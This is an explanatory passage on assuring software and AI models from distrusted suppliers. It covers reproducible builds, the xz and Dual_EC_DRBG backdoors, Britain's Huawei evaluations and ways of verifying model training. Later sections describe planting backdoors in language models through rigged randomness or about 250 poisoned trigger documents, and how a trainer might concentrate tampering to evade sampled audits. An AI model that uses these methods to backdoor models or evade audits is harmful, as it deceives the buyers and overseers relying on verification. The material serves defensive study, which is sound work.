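Once the bank trusts a compiler, it can use that compiler to check other programs. This is simplest with a *reproducible build*, a process that always turns the same source code into a bit-for-bit identical program. The bank compiles the source code itself and compares the result with the supplier's program. Many builds fail this test for mundane reasons, such as recording the time of compilation. British evaluators of Huawei's telecoms equipment had great trouble matching programs to source code.

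If several organisations rebuild the program independently and get the same result, an attacker would have to compromise all of them. But if they all use the same altered compiler, their rebuilds aren't independent. They will reproduce the same backdoor, and their agreement will make the program look safer than it is.

Most buyers won't rebuild a program themselves, and many suppliers won't release their source code. Buyers can instead rely on a signed record of how the program was built. The main standard for these records is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). Version 1.2 has one set of levels for building a program and another for managing its source code. Each level includes the requirements of those below it.

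| Level | What it adds | What it is meant to exclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build 1 | A record of who built the program, how, and from what | Mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version (the record is easy to forge) |
| Build 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Changes to the program after the build |
| Build 3 | The service isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing secrets out of their reach | Tampering during the build |
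| Source 1 | A version control system | Confusion about which version is which |
| Source 2 | A permanent history, with signed records of who changed what and when | Secretly rewriting the history |
| Source 3 | The hosting system enforces the project's own rules | Bypassing those rules |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people review every change | Changes made by one insider alone |

SLSA's Build 0 level provides no guarantee. Even Build 3 protects only against attackers who can't exploit a serious flaw in the build service. SLSA doesn't require reproducible builds, though a supplier can use independent rebuilding to meet the build requirements.

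A program's level also doesn't cover the outside packages it includes, which need their own checks. And SLSA has no solution for a closed-source supplier that deliberately writes malicious software, which is a serious limitation for the bank because it distrusts the training company itself. A Build 3 record could show that nobody interfered with the company's software on its way to the bank, but the company could have put the backdoor in the software itself.

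### The xz backdoor

In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz Utils, a free compression tool included in most versions of Linux. On some systems, the backdoor let its maker run commands through the standard program for remote login. It had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but few stable ones.

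The backdoor accepted only commands signed with its maker's private key, so testers could not feasibly have triggered it. The same is true of Goldwasser and colleagues' signature-based backdoor.

Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed useful work to the project for more than two years. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same attacker, urged the original maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer who could publish releases, and planted the backdoor in two parts. Most of the code was in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files. A script that added this code to the build was only in the *release archive*, the packaged copy of the source code that Linux distributions download.

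Diverse double-compiling would have found nothing, because the compilers had not been tampered with. Reproducible builds would not have helped much either, because every distribution that correctly rebuilt the tool from the same archive would have got the same backdoor.

The script was in the archive but not in the repository, so requiring a hosted service to produce the archive directly from the repository could have exposed it. People could also have compared the archive with the repository by hand, but such archives often include generated scripts that aren't in the repository, so an extra one didn't stand out.

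This requirement would have made the attack harder to hide but would not have prevented it. As a maintainer, Jia Tan could have put the script in the repository. Other people might have noticed it there, but the signed record would still have been accurate.

Source 4 would have required a second trusted person to approve the changes. That person could have questioned the script but would have been unlikely to catch the disguised files, because people can't read compressed files by eye and would expect to find some in a compression tool. SLSA traces software back only as far as its source code, so it doesn't require anyone to explain how they made a test file. It also permits contributors to use pseudonyms, so if the attacker had got two accounts accepted as trusted reviewers, they could have used each to approve the other's changes.

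### A valid signature on a malicious package

Signed records had a more direct test on 11 May 2026, when attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of tools for web developers. The malicious code then spread to packages from other organisations, including the French AI company Mistral, and affected more than 170 packages in all. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the attackers took a genuine credential from the memory of a machine building the software and used it to sign build records that nobody could distinguish from real ones.

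Several reports described these records as valid at Build 3. SLSA disputes this because the build service didn't isolate builds as that level requires. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but it seems to be right. Build 3 requires that builds can't influence each other and that a build's steps can't reach the secrets that sign its record, but the attackers corrupted a cache that builds used and took a credential from a running build.

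A buyer who checked only that the signature was valid would have accepted the packages. The signature shows which service's credentials signed the record, but the buyer needs separate evidence that the service is secure. The attack is therefore an undercutting defeater for the step from "the signature is valid" to "nobody tampered with the build".

### Numbers with a secret relationship

Even if the bank has read all the source code and matched it to the program, the code may contain numbers that nobody can explain. Cryptographic standards specify many such numbers. Whoever chose them may know a *trapdoor*, a secret fact about the numbers that makes it possible to break the system's security.

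The best-known case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator in a 2006 standard from NIST, the US standards agency. Programs use random numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

The standard specifies two points, P and Q, on an *elliptic curve*, which is a curve with a rule for adding two of its points to get a third. Adding i copies of Q together gives a point written iQ. *Dual_Ec_Drbg backdoor*, a blog post with a working demonstration, explains that calculating iQ is easy but working out i from Q and iQ is very hard.

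The generator keeps a secret number s. It takes its output from the point sQ, then uses the point sP to calculate the next secret number. Suppose the person who chose the points knows a number i for which P = iQ. They can multiply the output point by i:

i(sQ) = s(iQ) = sP

This gives them the generator's next secret number, and they can predict all its later output. (The generator leaves out a few bits of each output, but an attacker can try all the possibilities.)

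Some number i relates P and Q even if they were chosen honestly, and a trapdoor exists only if somebody knows i. Someone who wants a trapdoor can pick i at random and use it to calculate one point from the other. The resulting points have exactly the same distribution as honest random ones (the total variation distance is zero), so this trapdoor doesn't leave even the faint trace that Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor does. Testing the generator's output can't reveal the trapdoor either, because the same points produce the same numbers whether or not anybody knows i.

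The evidence against Dual_EC_DRBG came from documents. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) cites news reports from September 2013 about a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that cost $250 million a year and aimed, among other things, to insert vulnerabilities into systems and influence standards. The reports gave Dual_EC_DRBG as an example of a standard the agency had backdoored. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. Nobody has published the secret number, so the case still rests on provenance evidence and the lack of a good explanation for the points.

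### The seeds of the NIST curves

The NSA had also supplied numbers for the elliptic curves that NIST adopted in 2000, which now help secure much of the web. After 2013, people had more reason to worry about them. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, gives the equation for the main ones:

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

Nearly all values of b seem to be secure, but the suspicion was that the NSA knew of a rare kind of weak curve and chose b to get one.

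To guard against this, the standard derives b from a *seed*, a published 160-bit number, using a hash function, so nobody can choose b first and work backwards to a seed. However, the NSA could have tried seed after seed until one gave a weak curve. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) models this situation with an authority called Jerry, who produces a curve and whatever supporting data the public will accept, such as a seed. The public can check that the seed leads to the curve, but not how many other seeds Jerry rejected.

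The name was probably not a coincidence, because Jerry Solinas of the NSA had produced the real seeds. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes his recollection that they came from hashing a joke message, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Neither he nor a colleague who had written the code could remember the exact words. Solinas died in early 2023. That October, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a $12,288 reward for finding the original message, tripled if the winner gave it to charity.

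In October 2026 a team at Anthropic found the answer using one of the company's Claude models, and donated the money to a non-profit that runs security services for the web. As Valsorda (2026) explains in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, the seeds came from drand48, a simple random-number generator available on most Unix computers, and not from a joke message. The generator was started with the date and time. The program took 20 bytes from it, tried them as a seed, and took the next 20 if the resulting curve was unsuitable. For P-256, the most widely used of the curves, the starting time was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd tried.

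The search started with a guess that the software had used a 1990s random-number generator. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) reports that Claude noticed a zero at the start of every 32-bit block in some related seeds, a pattern that would occur by chance only once in 5,810 cases. This fitted a member of the drand48 family. Such generators are easy to run backwards, so Claude could use the seeds to recover the times that had been used to start the generator. Ten seeds, those for the five main NIST curves and five from an older banking standard, all led to times between May 1997 and April 1998.

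Valsorda wrote his own version of the program and got the same seeds. This is much like a reproducible build, except that the result is a number instead of a program.

The match can't be a coincidence. There are about 2^26 seconds in two years, and all the published seeds were among the first 2^13 candidates from their starting times. Therefore, about 2^39 of the 2^160 possible seeds fit the explanation. An unrelated seed would have about a 1 in 2^121 chance of fitting it, and ten seeds do.

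### Why the clock counts against a backdoor

Because the seeds came from a clock, the NSA had far fewer to choose from. Valsorda generously supposes that it could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 usable candidates after that, which allows 2^26 × 2^4 = 2^30 choices, or about a billion.

In 2017, Bernstein and Lange described how someone choosing among 2^70 seeds could have found a curve in a hypothetical weak class. If that takes about 2^70 attempts, a billion attempts (about 2^30) would have roughly a one in a trillion chance of success. The NSA might also have picked a convenient generator, but choosing from a thousand of them would raise the total only to about 2^40 attempts.

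This limit doesn't depend on Solinas's honesty or on his memory, which turned out to be wrong. Even if the NSA had wanted a weak curve, every seed it published is on the short list of those that the clock and the generator could produce. Tests of the curves could not have given this assurance, because they can look only for known weaknesses, and a curve with a weakness known only to the NSA would have passed.

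The limit on choices rules out deliberately finding a weak curve only if such curves are very rare. If one curve in a million had a secret weakness, a billion choices would include about a thousand weak ones, and the NSA could have chosen one of them. Cook therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that the researchers "showed that the NIST curves were not seeded with a backdoor".

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, two mathematicians who work on elliptic curves, argued in 2015 that the NSA was unlikely to have known of a weakness that outside researchers had missed for more than 15 years. That period is now more than 25 years. Their argument is strongest for a common weakness, because researchers have had more chances to find it. The argument against a rare weakness is the time needed to search for a curve that has it.

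Some details remain unexplained. About half the usable candidates in the program's runs never became published curves. For P-256, the 876th candidate would have worked but was skipped. The P-224 run skipped three, and the runs for P-384 and P-521 skipped none. Valsorda suspects a bug or a quirk in how the program checked candidates, but no explanation he tried fits well. His allowance of 16 candidates more than covers the skipped ones, so they don't leave room for a search for rare weak curves.

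Owen adds that one seed for a different type of NIST curve still has no explanation, and neither do most of the *base points*, the fixed starting points for calculations on each curve. These unexplained points matter less than the one that was the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG. Choosing a special base point on these curves would not make secret keys easier to find, because anyone who could work out the keys using one base point could also do so using any other.

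## The British evaluation of Huawei network equipment

Huawei, a Chinese company that the British government regarded as a high-risk supplier, made much of the country's phone and broadband equipment. From 2010, evaluators with access to Huawei's source code tried to work out how safely the country could use that equipment. Their work is the longest public attempt to assure a government about a supplier it distrusts.

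### The centre in Banbury

Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network. In 2010 it agreed to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) explains that the centre's main duty was to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and its director until 2015 had spent 40 years at GCHQ. Verdict reported that Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible for telecoms in 2020, said the centre legally belonged to Huawei to protect the company's intellectual property.

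In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised this arrangement as "self-policing" and wanted GCHQ employees to run the evaluations, according to Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit* (2013). The government responded with a review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), which concluded that the centre was independent enough but needed closer supervision, so an oversight board started work in early 2014. A GCHQ official chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and other members came from government and the network operators.

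Each year the board had the accounting firm Ernst & Young check whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre. The auditors looked at budgets, hiring, the choice of products and the handling of reports, and found only minor problems. In 2019, for example, Huawei received three reports on low-impact issues before the government or the operators did. GCHQ, and later its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), assessed the quality of the technical work, which the audit did not cover.

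The centre was small for its task. In 2020 it had 39 staff and produced 30 reports: 24 were product evaluations, which test a product by itself, five tested products as part of a particular operator's network, and one was about software quality. Vetting made recruitment slow. The 359 applications received between April and December 2015 led to eight hires.

The centre evaluated each relevant product about once every two years, but a product could have several versions. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the evaluators had to analyse each one separately.

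### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

In its 2015 report, the board accepted that the risks to national security from Huawei's involvement had been "sufficiently mitigated". It repeated this in the *Annual Report 2016* and in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017). In the *Annual Report 2018* it could offer "only limited assurance" that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated, and it used the same wording in the *Annual Report 2019* and the *Annual Report 2020*. The *Annual Report 2021* found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's products, though the NCSC expected to give better assurance if a new telecoms security law worked as intended.

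| Year of work | Staff | Product evaluations | The board's conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 25 | 5 | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2015 | 30 | 10 | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2016 | – | – | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | – | 27 | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 38 | 39 | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 39 | 42 | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 39 | 24 | No overall improvement in product quality |

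The board's assurance fell even as the centre gained staff, improved its tools and got better at evaluation, because its findings gave the board less reason for confidence.

The early conclusions also rested on incomplete evidence. Huawei's headquarters had been sending Banbury only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to send all the code, and every new package contained more code than the one it replaced. The board described this problem in 2017 but kept the phrase "sufficiently mitigated" for one more year.

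### Code that might not be the installed code

The grade was lower mainly because the evaluators could not show that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. This is the same kind of defeater as when the bank tested last month's version of its classifier.

The evaluators wanted to build each product from source and compare the result with the program Huawei had released. They called this *binary equivalence*. It is less strict than a reproducible build, because the two programs may differ as long as someone can explain the differences. The centre first tried it in 2011 and failed because it did not have all the code. In 2016 the board still thought the work was promising.

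After Huawei supplied the rest of the code, the builds still could not be repeated. The evaluators found several causes:

- The machines that Huawei used for builds contained leftovers from earlier builds.
- Some compilers could produce different programs from the same source code.
- Components with the same version number sometimes had significantly different contents.

The centre had reported many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected the findings at the time. By early 2018, after a great deal of work, one product could be built repeatably. No British operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks couldn't provide.

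Progress was faster after that. The centre had verified eight builds by the end of 2019, and in 2020 Huawei supplied eight that met the requirement. It also promised to do the same for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. But in the 2020 report the NCSC still called matching "a bespoke project", because it took special effort each time, and doubted that it would last.

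The board pointed out in 2019 that a match provides no assurance about quality or security. Huawei also supplied the build environments, so a match would not have ruled out Thompson's attack. Matching covers only software, and when US sanctions led Huawei to replace American components, the centre expected to need much more hardware analysis to reach the same level of confidence.

### Old parts from other suppliers

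Huawei's products also contained third-party software, which the company managed badly. Many circuit boards ran an old operating system whose maker would stop mainstream support in 2020, although Huawei planned to support the products for longer. All programs on this system shared memory, so an attacker who exploited a flaw in one could take over the rest. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% by the end of 2020. A further 23% had reached the end of their supported life, which left 25% to deal with.

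The evaluators also compared two versions of the software in a 4G base station. The older one contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, as well as 304 partial copies. The newer one had only six complete copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006. An attacker could look these up and exploit them without needing a backdoor.

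The NCSC had limited confidence that Huawei understood what any given build contained. This rules out the approach that aviation engineers take, in which the maker accounts for every part of a program. Even an honest supplier can't vouch for a product if it doesn't know what is in it.

### What the board did and did not conclude

Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a law firm's briefing, called the 2019 report the most detailed public statement of concern about Huawei's security by any national government up to then. Readers could easily confuse three claims that the board kept apart:

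- *The products had serious defects.* The evaluators reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018 alone. This claim is well supported, because an evaluator who finds a flaw can demonstrate it.
- *The Chinese state did not cause those defects.* The NCSC believed this and blamed poor engineering. It was a judgement about the flaws that the evaluators had found, so it didn't cover any that they had missed.
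- *The products had no hidden functions.* The board never certified this.

Four days after the 2019 report came out, Huawei (2019) published a response from its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, who said the report showed that "Huawei's equipment has no backdoors". The report did not show this; at most, it supports the claim that the evaluators had found no flaw that the NCSC blamed on the Chinese state. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* argued more convincingly that finding these problems showed the evaluation was working, as the NCSC had already said.

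### Telling a planted flaw from a mistake

A security specialist told IT World Canada that nobody can say for certain whether a programmer put a vulnerability into code deliberately or by accident. He added that Huawei's unreliable builds would make backdoors hard to find. Two discoveries by the centre show how hard it can be to tell a deliberate vulnerability from an accidental one.

Some source code in the 4G base station appeared to call a safe function for copying data, but a line elsewhere redefined that function's name so that the compiler used an unsafe function instead. This could easily mislead anyone checking the code for unsafe functions. The NCSC suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice rather than fixing it, though a saboteur could have written the same line.

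In 2019 the evaluators found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's broadband equipment, and Huawei fixed them. The fix added a command that switched off some of the product's other protections. Such a command would be useful to an attacker, but the NCSC attributed it to Huawei's poor process for fixing vulnerabilities.

The NCSC's explanation is plausible because Huawei made so many mistakes. Suppose a careless supplier's products contain 300 accidental flaws and a spy adds one that looks like the others. Each flaw then has a 1 in 301 chance of being deliberate. If the spy added one to a careful supplier's three accidental flaws, the chance would be 1 in 4, and investigators could examine all four closely. So carelessness helps hide a planted flaw, even if the people who were careless are innocent.

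Good records would help investigators tell the difference by showing who wrote a flaw, who approved it and whether the same person had made similar mistakes elsewhere. The NCSC expected Huawei to be able to trace each program back to its code and its programmers, but in 2019 it had limited confidence that the company could find the root cause of a problem.

Evaluators can get a planted flaw removed without knowing it was deliberate, as long as they report it and the supplier fixes it properly. But they would miss the warning that someone was planting flaws and might have planted others. A malicious supplier would also learn from the reports which kinds of flaw the evaluators could find. From 2012 the centre normally sent its findings to Huawei, the NCSC and the affected operators at the same time, though in 2019 it delayed giving Huawei the details of a vulnerability of national significance.

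The number of flaws that evaluators find is also a poor guide to how many remain. The centre reported significantly more flaws in 2019 than in 2018, which the NCSC attributed to the centre's growing effectiveness and to some especially badly written components. If better tools found more flaws, earlier evaluations had probably missed some. The steady discoveries were evidence of the centre's skill, as the NCSC said, but only a trial with planted flaws could have measured its detection rate.

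### How the government responded

The government did not remove Huawei's equipment straight away, despite the limited assurance. The NCSC argued in 2019 that the equipment already in use was manageable because people in Britain understood its defects fairly well, thanks to the centre. Operators also designed their networks so that attackers would have trouble reaching most of the equipment. The NCSC was more worried about new products, which the centre had not yet examined.

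Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving it. The board welcomed the money but described it as an initial budget for "as yet unspecified activities". In 2020 Huawei fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported, but the board still saw no overall improvement in quality.

In January 2020 the government announced restrictions on high-risk suppliers. One required each supplier to have its own plan for managing the risk, and the NCSC had agreed one only with Huawei. The centre's work was a fundamental part of that plan.

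In July 2020 the government reversed its policy and announced that Huawei equipment had to be removed from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The immediate reason was a change in US sanctions that May. The NCSC feared that the new rules would prevent it from getting enough assurance about some products, and it advised operators to stop buying them. The oversight board had no part in the decision. The centre was also under US sanctions because it was part of Huawei, so in November 2020 it moved to a new company, which Huawei still owned indirectly.

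The government has since closed the oversight board, although Huawei equipment is still in use, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. The department responsible says "stronger departmental governance arrangements" have replaced it.

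## Tracing a trained model to its data, code and randomness

The bank can check the software around its classifier by reading the source code and rebuilding the program. The classifier's weights are more like the compiled program than the source code, since nobody wrote them and people learn little by reading them. The nearest thing to source code is everything that went into training, and the training run is like compiling it. So the bank could ask the company for all those inputs, repeat the run and see whether it gets the same weights.

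Five inputs determine the weights. A trainer can record most of them with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. Publishing the hash before training commits the trainer to an input without revealing it.

| Input | What the trainer can record | What an auditor can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | A hash of every document, and the order of use | Whether a particular document is in the recorded data |
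| Training code | The exact version, settings and software libraries | The code itself, by reading and running it |
| Random numbers | The generator and its starting value, called the *seed* | Whether that seed produces those numbers, but not whether the trainer chose it fairly |
| Hardware | The type and number of chips, and their driver versions | Whether a re-run on the same or other chips gives the same result |
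| Earlier checkpoint | A hash of the weights that training started from | Whether the run really started from that file |

The checkpoint that training starts from is easy to overlook. Many companies fine-tune somebody else's model. Such a company could document its own training perfectly and still pass on a backdoor from the original model, so the original model needs its own record too.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a fairly complete record. For each run, the trainer publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and the settings, along with a public seed, a hash of the final weights and a proof that connects them. A signed record identifies who made the claims in it, but checking those claims requires a proof or a re-run.

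### Why a second run gives different weights

Computers round nearly every result when they calculate with fractions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,000.4 rounds down to 1,000 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, split long sums into thousands of parts, and different types of GPU combine the parts in different orders.

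*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes. Some chips round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat the very smallest numbers as zero. Changing the number of chips can change the order in which the model sees its data. Even the same seed can give different random numbers. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that one standard function gave identical results on five types of GPU only for lists of up to 40,960 numbers.

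Each training step builds on the last, so a difference in the final digit can grow. As *Hawkeye* (2026) points out, even an honestly performed computation may not match an auditor's re-run. An auditor could accept small differences, but an attacker might then hide a change within that tolerance.

### Replaying training exactly

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed these differences by fixing the order of every sum, the rounding rules, the random-number generator and the order of the data. They then trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The run took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs and cost about five times as much as ordinary optimised training. It is the best public example of a reproducible build for a language model.

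Anyone can replay a single step of this run, even on a home computer, and compare the result with a published hash. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, one of their GPUs would need about 15 minutes per step and more than two years for the whole run. They want many volunteers to check different steps. But the volunteers would all use Gensyn's proprietary library for the arithmetic, so their results wouldn't be fully independent, just as several rebuilds of a program with the same compiler aren't fully independent.

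Checking a random sample of steps during training takes less computation. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every update to the weights in a signed chain, with fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after, and replay about 1% of the updates. For a model with 2 billion weights, this added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to memory use. Auditors can later use the record to check whether the training data included a particular text.

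If a trainer tampers with k updates and the system replays each one with probability q, the chance that it replays at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q at 1%, this probability is about 92% for 250 altered updates, 22% for 25, and 1% for a single one. In their tests of tampered data, Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly over training and detected harmful amounts almost every time. A trainer who knew the system could try to do all the damage in a few updates. The bank could then replay more updates, which would take more computation.

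Liu and Sharma's system also has to run on the distrusted trainer's computers. Their fast version uses a deliberately scrambled program to sign the records, and they assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate it. The bank would need a reason to believe that, because a trainer who did either could sign a false record.

### Proving that training followed the rules

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a trainer show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. The bank can check such a proof in seconds, relying on cryptography instead of on the trainer's hardware. But making the proof is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning, which changes only a small add-on to the model, takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times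 as long as the step itself, so a run of 1,000 steps would take roughly 34 to 69 hours to prove. Proving the whole of a large model's main training this way would take far more computation.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by leaving out the training history and proving only how well the finished model scores. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit it. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. This would stop a trainer from submitting one model for testing and selling another. But the evidence is still behavioural, so the test would miss behaviour that depends on a rare trigger as easily as any other test would.

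*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes the most ambitious design, which is for the main training of the largest models. The trainer would commit to the data, the method and the starting weights, then publish hashes of intermediate results as training proceeds. Devices that the auditor controls would record the traffic between machines, so that the trainer couldn't invent a run. The auditor would pick steps at random, and the trainer would have to prove that those steps followed the declared method.

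They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. Nobody has built it yet, and they estimate that a working prototype is about three years away. They also list 13 open problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, which is a large part of how developers shape modern models after their main training.

Sampling can miss small changes here too. Checking 4,605 random entries in a table of results would almost certainly detect tampering if a trainer had altered 1% of the entries, but would have only about a 0.5% chance of detecting it if the trainer had altered one in a million.

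| Work | Largest model | What it establishes | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion weights | Anyone can replay any step exactly | About 5 times ordinary training |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | A random 1% of updates followed the declared method | Up to 19% more time |
| Fine-tuning proofs reviewed by Xia and colleagues | 13 billion | One step followed the declared method | About 1,000 times the step |
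| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | A fixed model gets a stated score on the auditor's test | About two minutes for the main operations |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | 405 billion (planned) | Randomly chosen steps followed the declared method | 2–10% (estimated) |

### Random numbers need their own control

A training run could pass all these checks even if its random numbers were rigged, and rigging them is enough to plant the white-box backdoor described by Goldwasser and colleagues. An exact replay with the same numbers would reproduce the backdoor.

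Requiring a fixed public generator helps, because the trainer can then choose only the seed and would have to try one after another in the hope of a useful result, as the NSA would have had to do with its curves. But the generator has to be sound. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) describes an attack on randomised smoothing that was hidden in a generator and that NIST's recommended tests failed to detect. So an auditor can't establish that random numbers are fair just by checking that they look random.

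After setting the starting weights, training still uses random numbers, for example to choose the order of the data and to make altered copies of training examples (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026, *One RNG to Rule Them All*). Earlier researchers showed that attackers could plant backdoors through either of these uses. Prabhu and colleagues also found popular machine-learning software that took its seed from a fixed piece of text or the system clock, so an outsider might guess it.

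Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The bank could supply the random numbers, the company could prove that it drew them fairly, or several parties could generate them together. The first is simplest, but whoever supplies the numbers could rig them. This risk may not matter when the bank is buying a model for its own use, but it would if a government supplied the numbers for a model that millions of people use.

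Joint generation avoids giving anyone that power:

1. Each party picks a random number and publishes its hash.
2. Once all the hashes are public, everyone reveals their number, and the others check it against the hash.
3. They combine the numbers bit by bit, so that changing a bit in any one number changes the same bit in the result.

The result is random if even one party was honest. Without the hashes, the last party could look at the other numbers and pick its own to get the result it wanted. Even with them, it could refuse to reveal its number if it disliked the outcome, so the parties need a rule for refusals.

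Public sources can also contribute randomness. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) discusses a NIST service that publishes 512 random bits every minute, which users can combine with other sources in the same way. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) instead derives the randomness from a hash of the training data. A trainer could make trivial changes to the data until the hash gave randomness that suited it. It's safer for the trainer to commit to the data and code first and then use random bits that nobody knew in advance.

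With these precautions, the bank could rule out a backdoor that depends on rigged starting numbers, including the one by Bogdanov and colleagues that no inspection can reliably find, because the trainer would have no feasible way to learn the secret list that works as the key.

This protects the bank only if the company supplies the computing power and somebody else designed the method. Many buyers hire a trainer for its expertise and may let it choose the network's structure. The company could then include the machinery for checking signatures, and an exact replay would show only that it followed its own design. Goldwasser and colleagues call this case considerably harder and leave it open. The bank would need an independent expert to review the method, including any choices that seem unjustified, such as an odd layer or an unexplained setting.

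### Two hundred and fifty documents

An attacker without access to a training run may still get text into its data, since developers collect much of that data from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise.

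The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor. The number of documents needed might differ for much larger models or for behaviours subtler than producing gibberish. However, when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, they also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

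This makes it impractical for people to check training data by reading a sample. If reviewers read a random share q of the documents, the chance that they miss all 250 poisoned documents is (1 − q)^250. To bring that chance below 5%, they have to read about 1.2% of the collection. The largest models in the study trained on 260 billion tokens. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, 1.2% would be about 3.1 million documents. A full-time reader would need about 26 years at one document a minute, and would have to recognise what might be the only poisoned document in the sample.

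Software can scan all the data, as in the monitoring for secret loyalties, but someone has to specify what to look for. An exact record of the data is most useful once someone has discovered a trigger. Investigators can then search the record for the trigger, find out where the documents containing it came from and identify other models trained on them.

### Evidence that a model never learned a subject

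A regulator worried about biological weapons may be able to use training data as positive evidence, because a model is less likely to be hiding knowledge of a subject if nothing in its data taught it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text on hazardous biology.

The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version sent some of these documents to a small AI classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the models did as well as before on unrelated subjects.

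O'Brien and colleagues had to test for ignorance carefully, because always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original multiple-choice test, where guessing should give 25%. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version that judged each answer separately, without showing the model the other options. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version.

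They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for at least 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Another test showed even more clearly whether the knowledge was hidden or absent. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly restored the biological knowledge in circuit-broken models, which must therefore have kept it, but did not restore it in the filtered models.

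That is good evidence of missing knowledge, and it gives the regulator a clean model for comparing learning speeds. But the filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone put it in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might not need to remember it. O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology and chemistry left in the training data. Filtering is much harder for abilities such as deception, which have no distinctive vocabulary and appear in novels, history and ordinary conversation.

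### Checking the record before accepting a model

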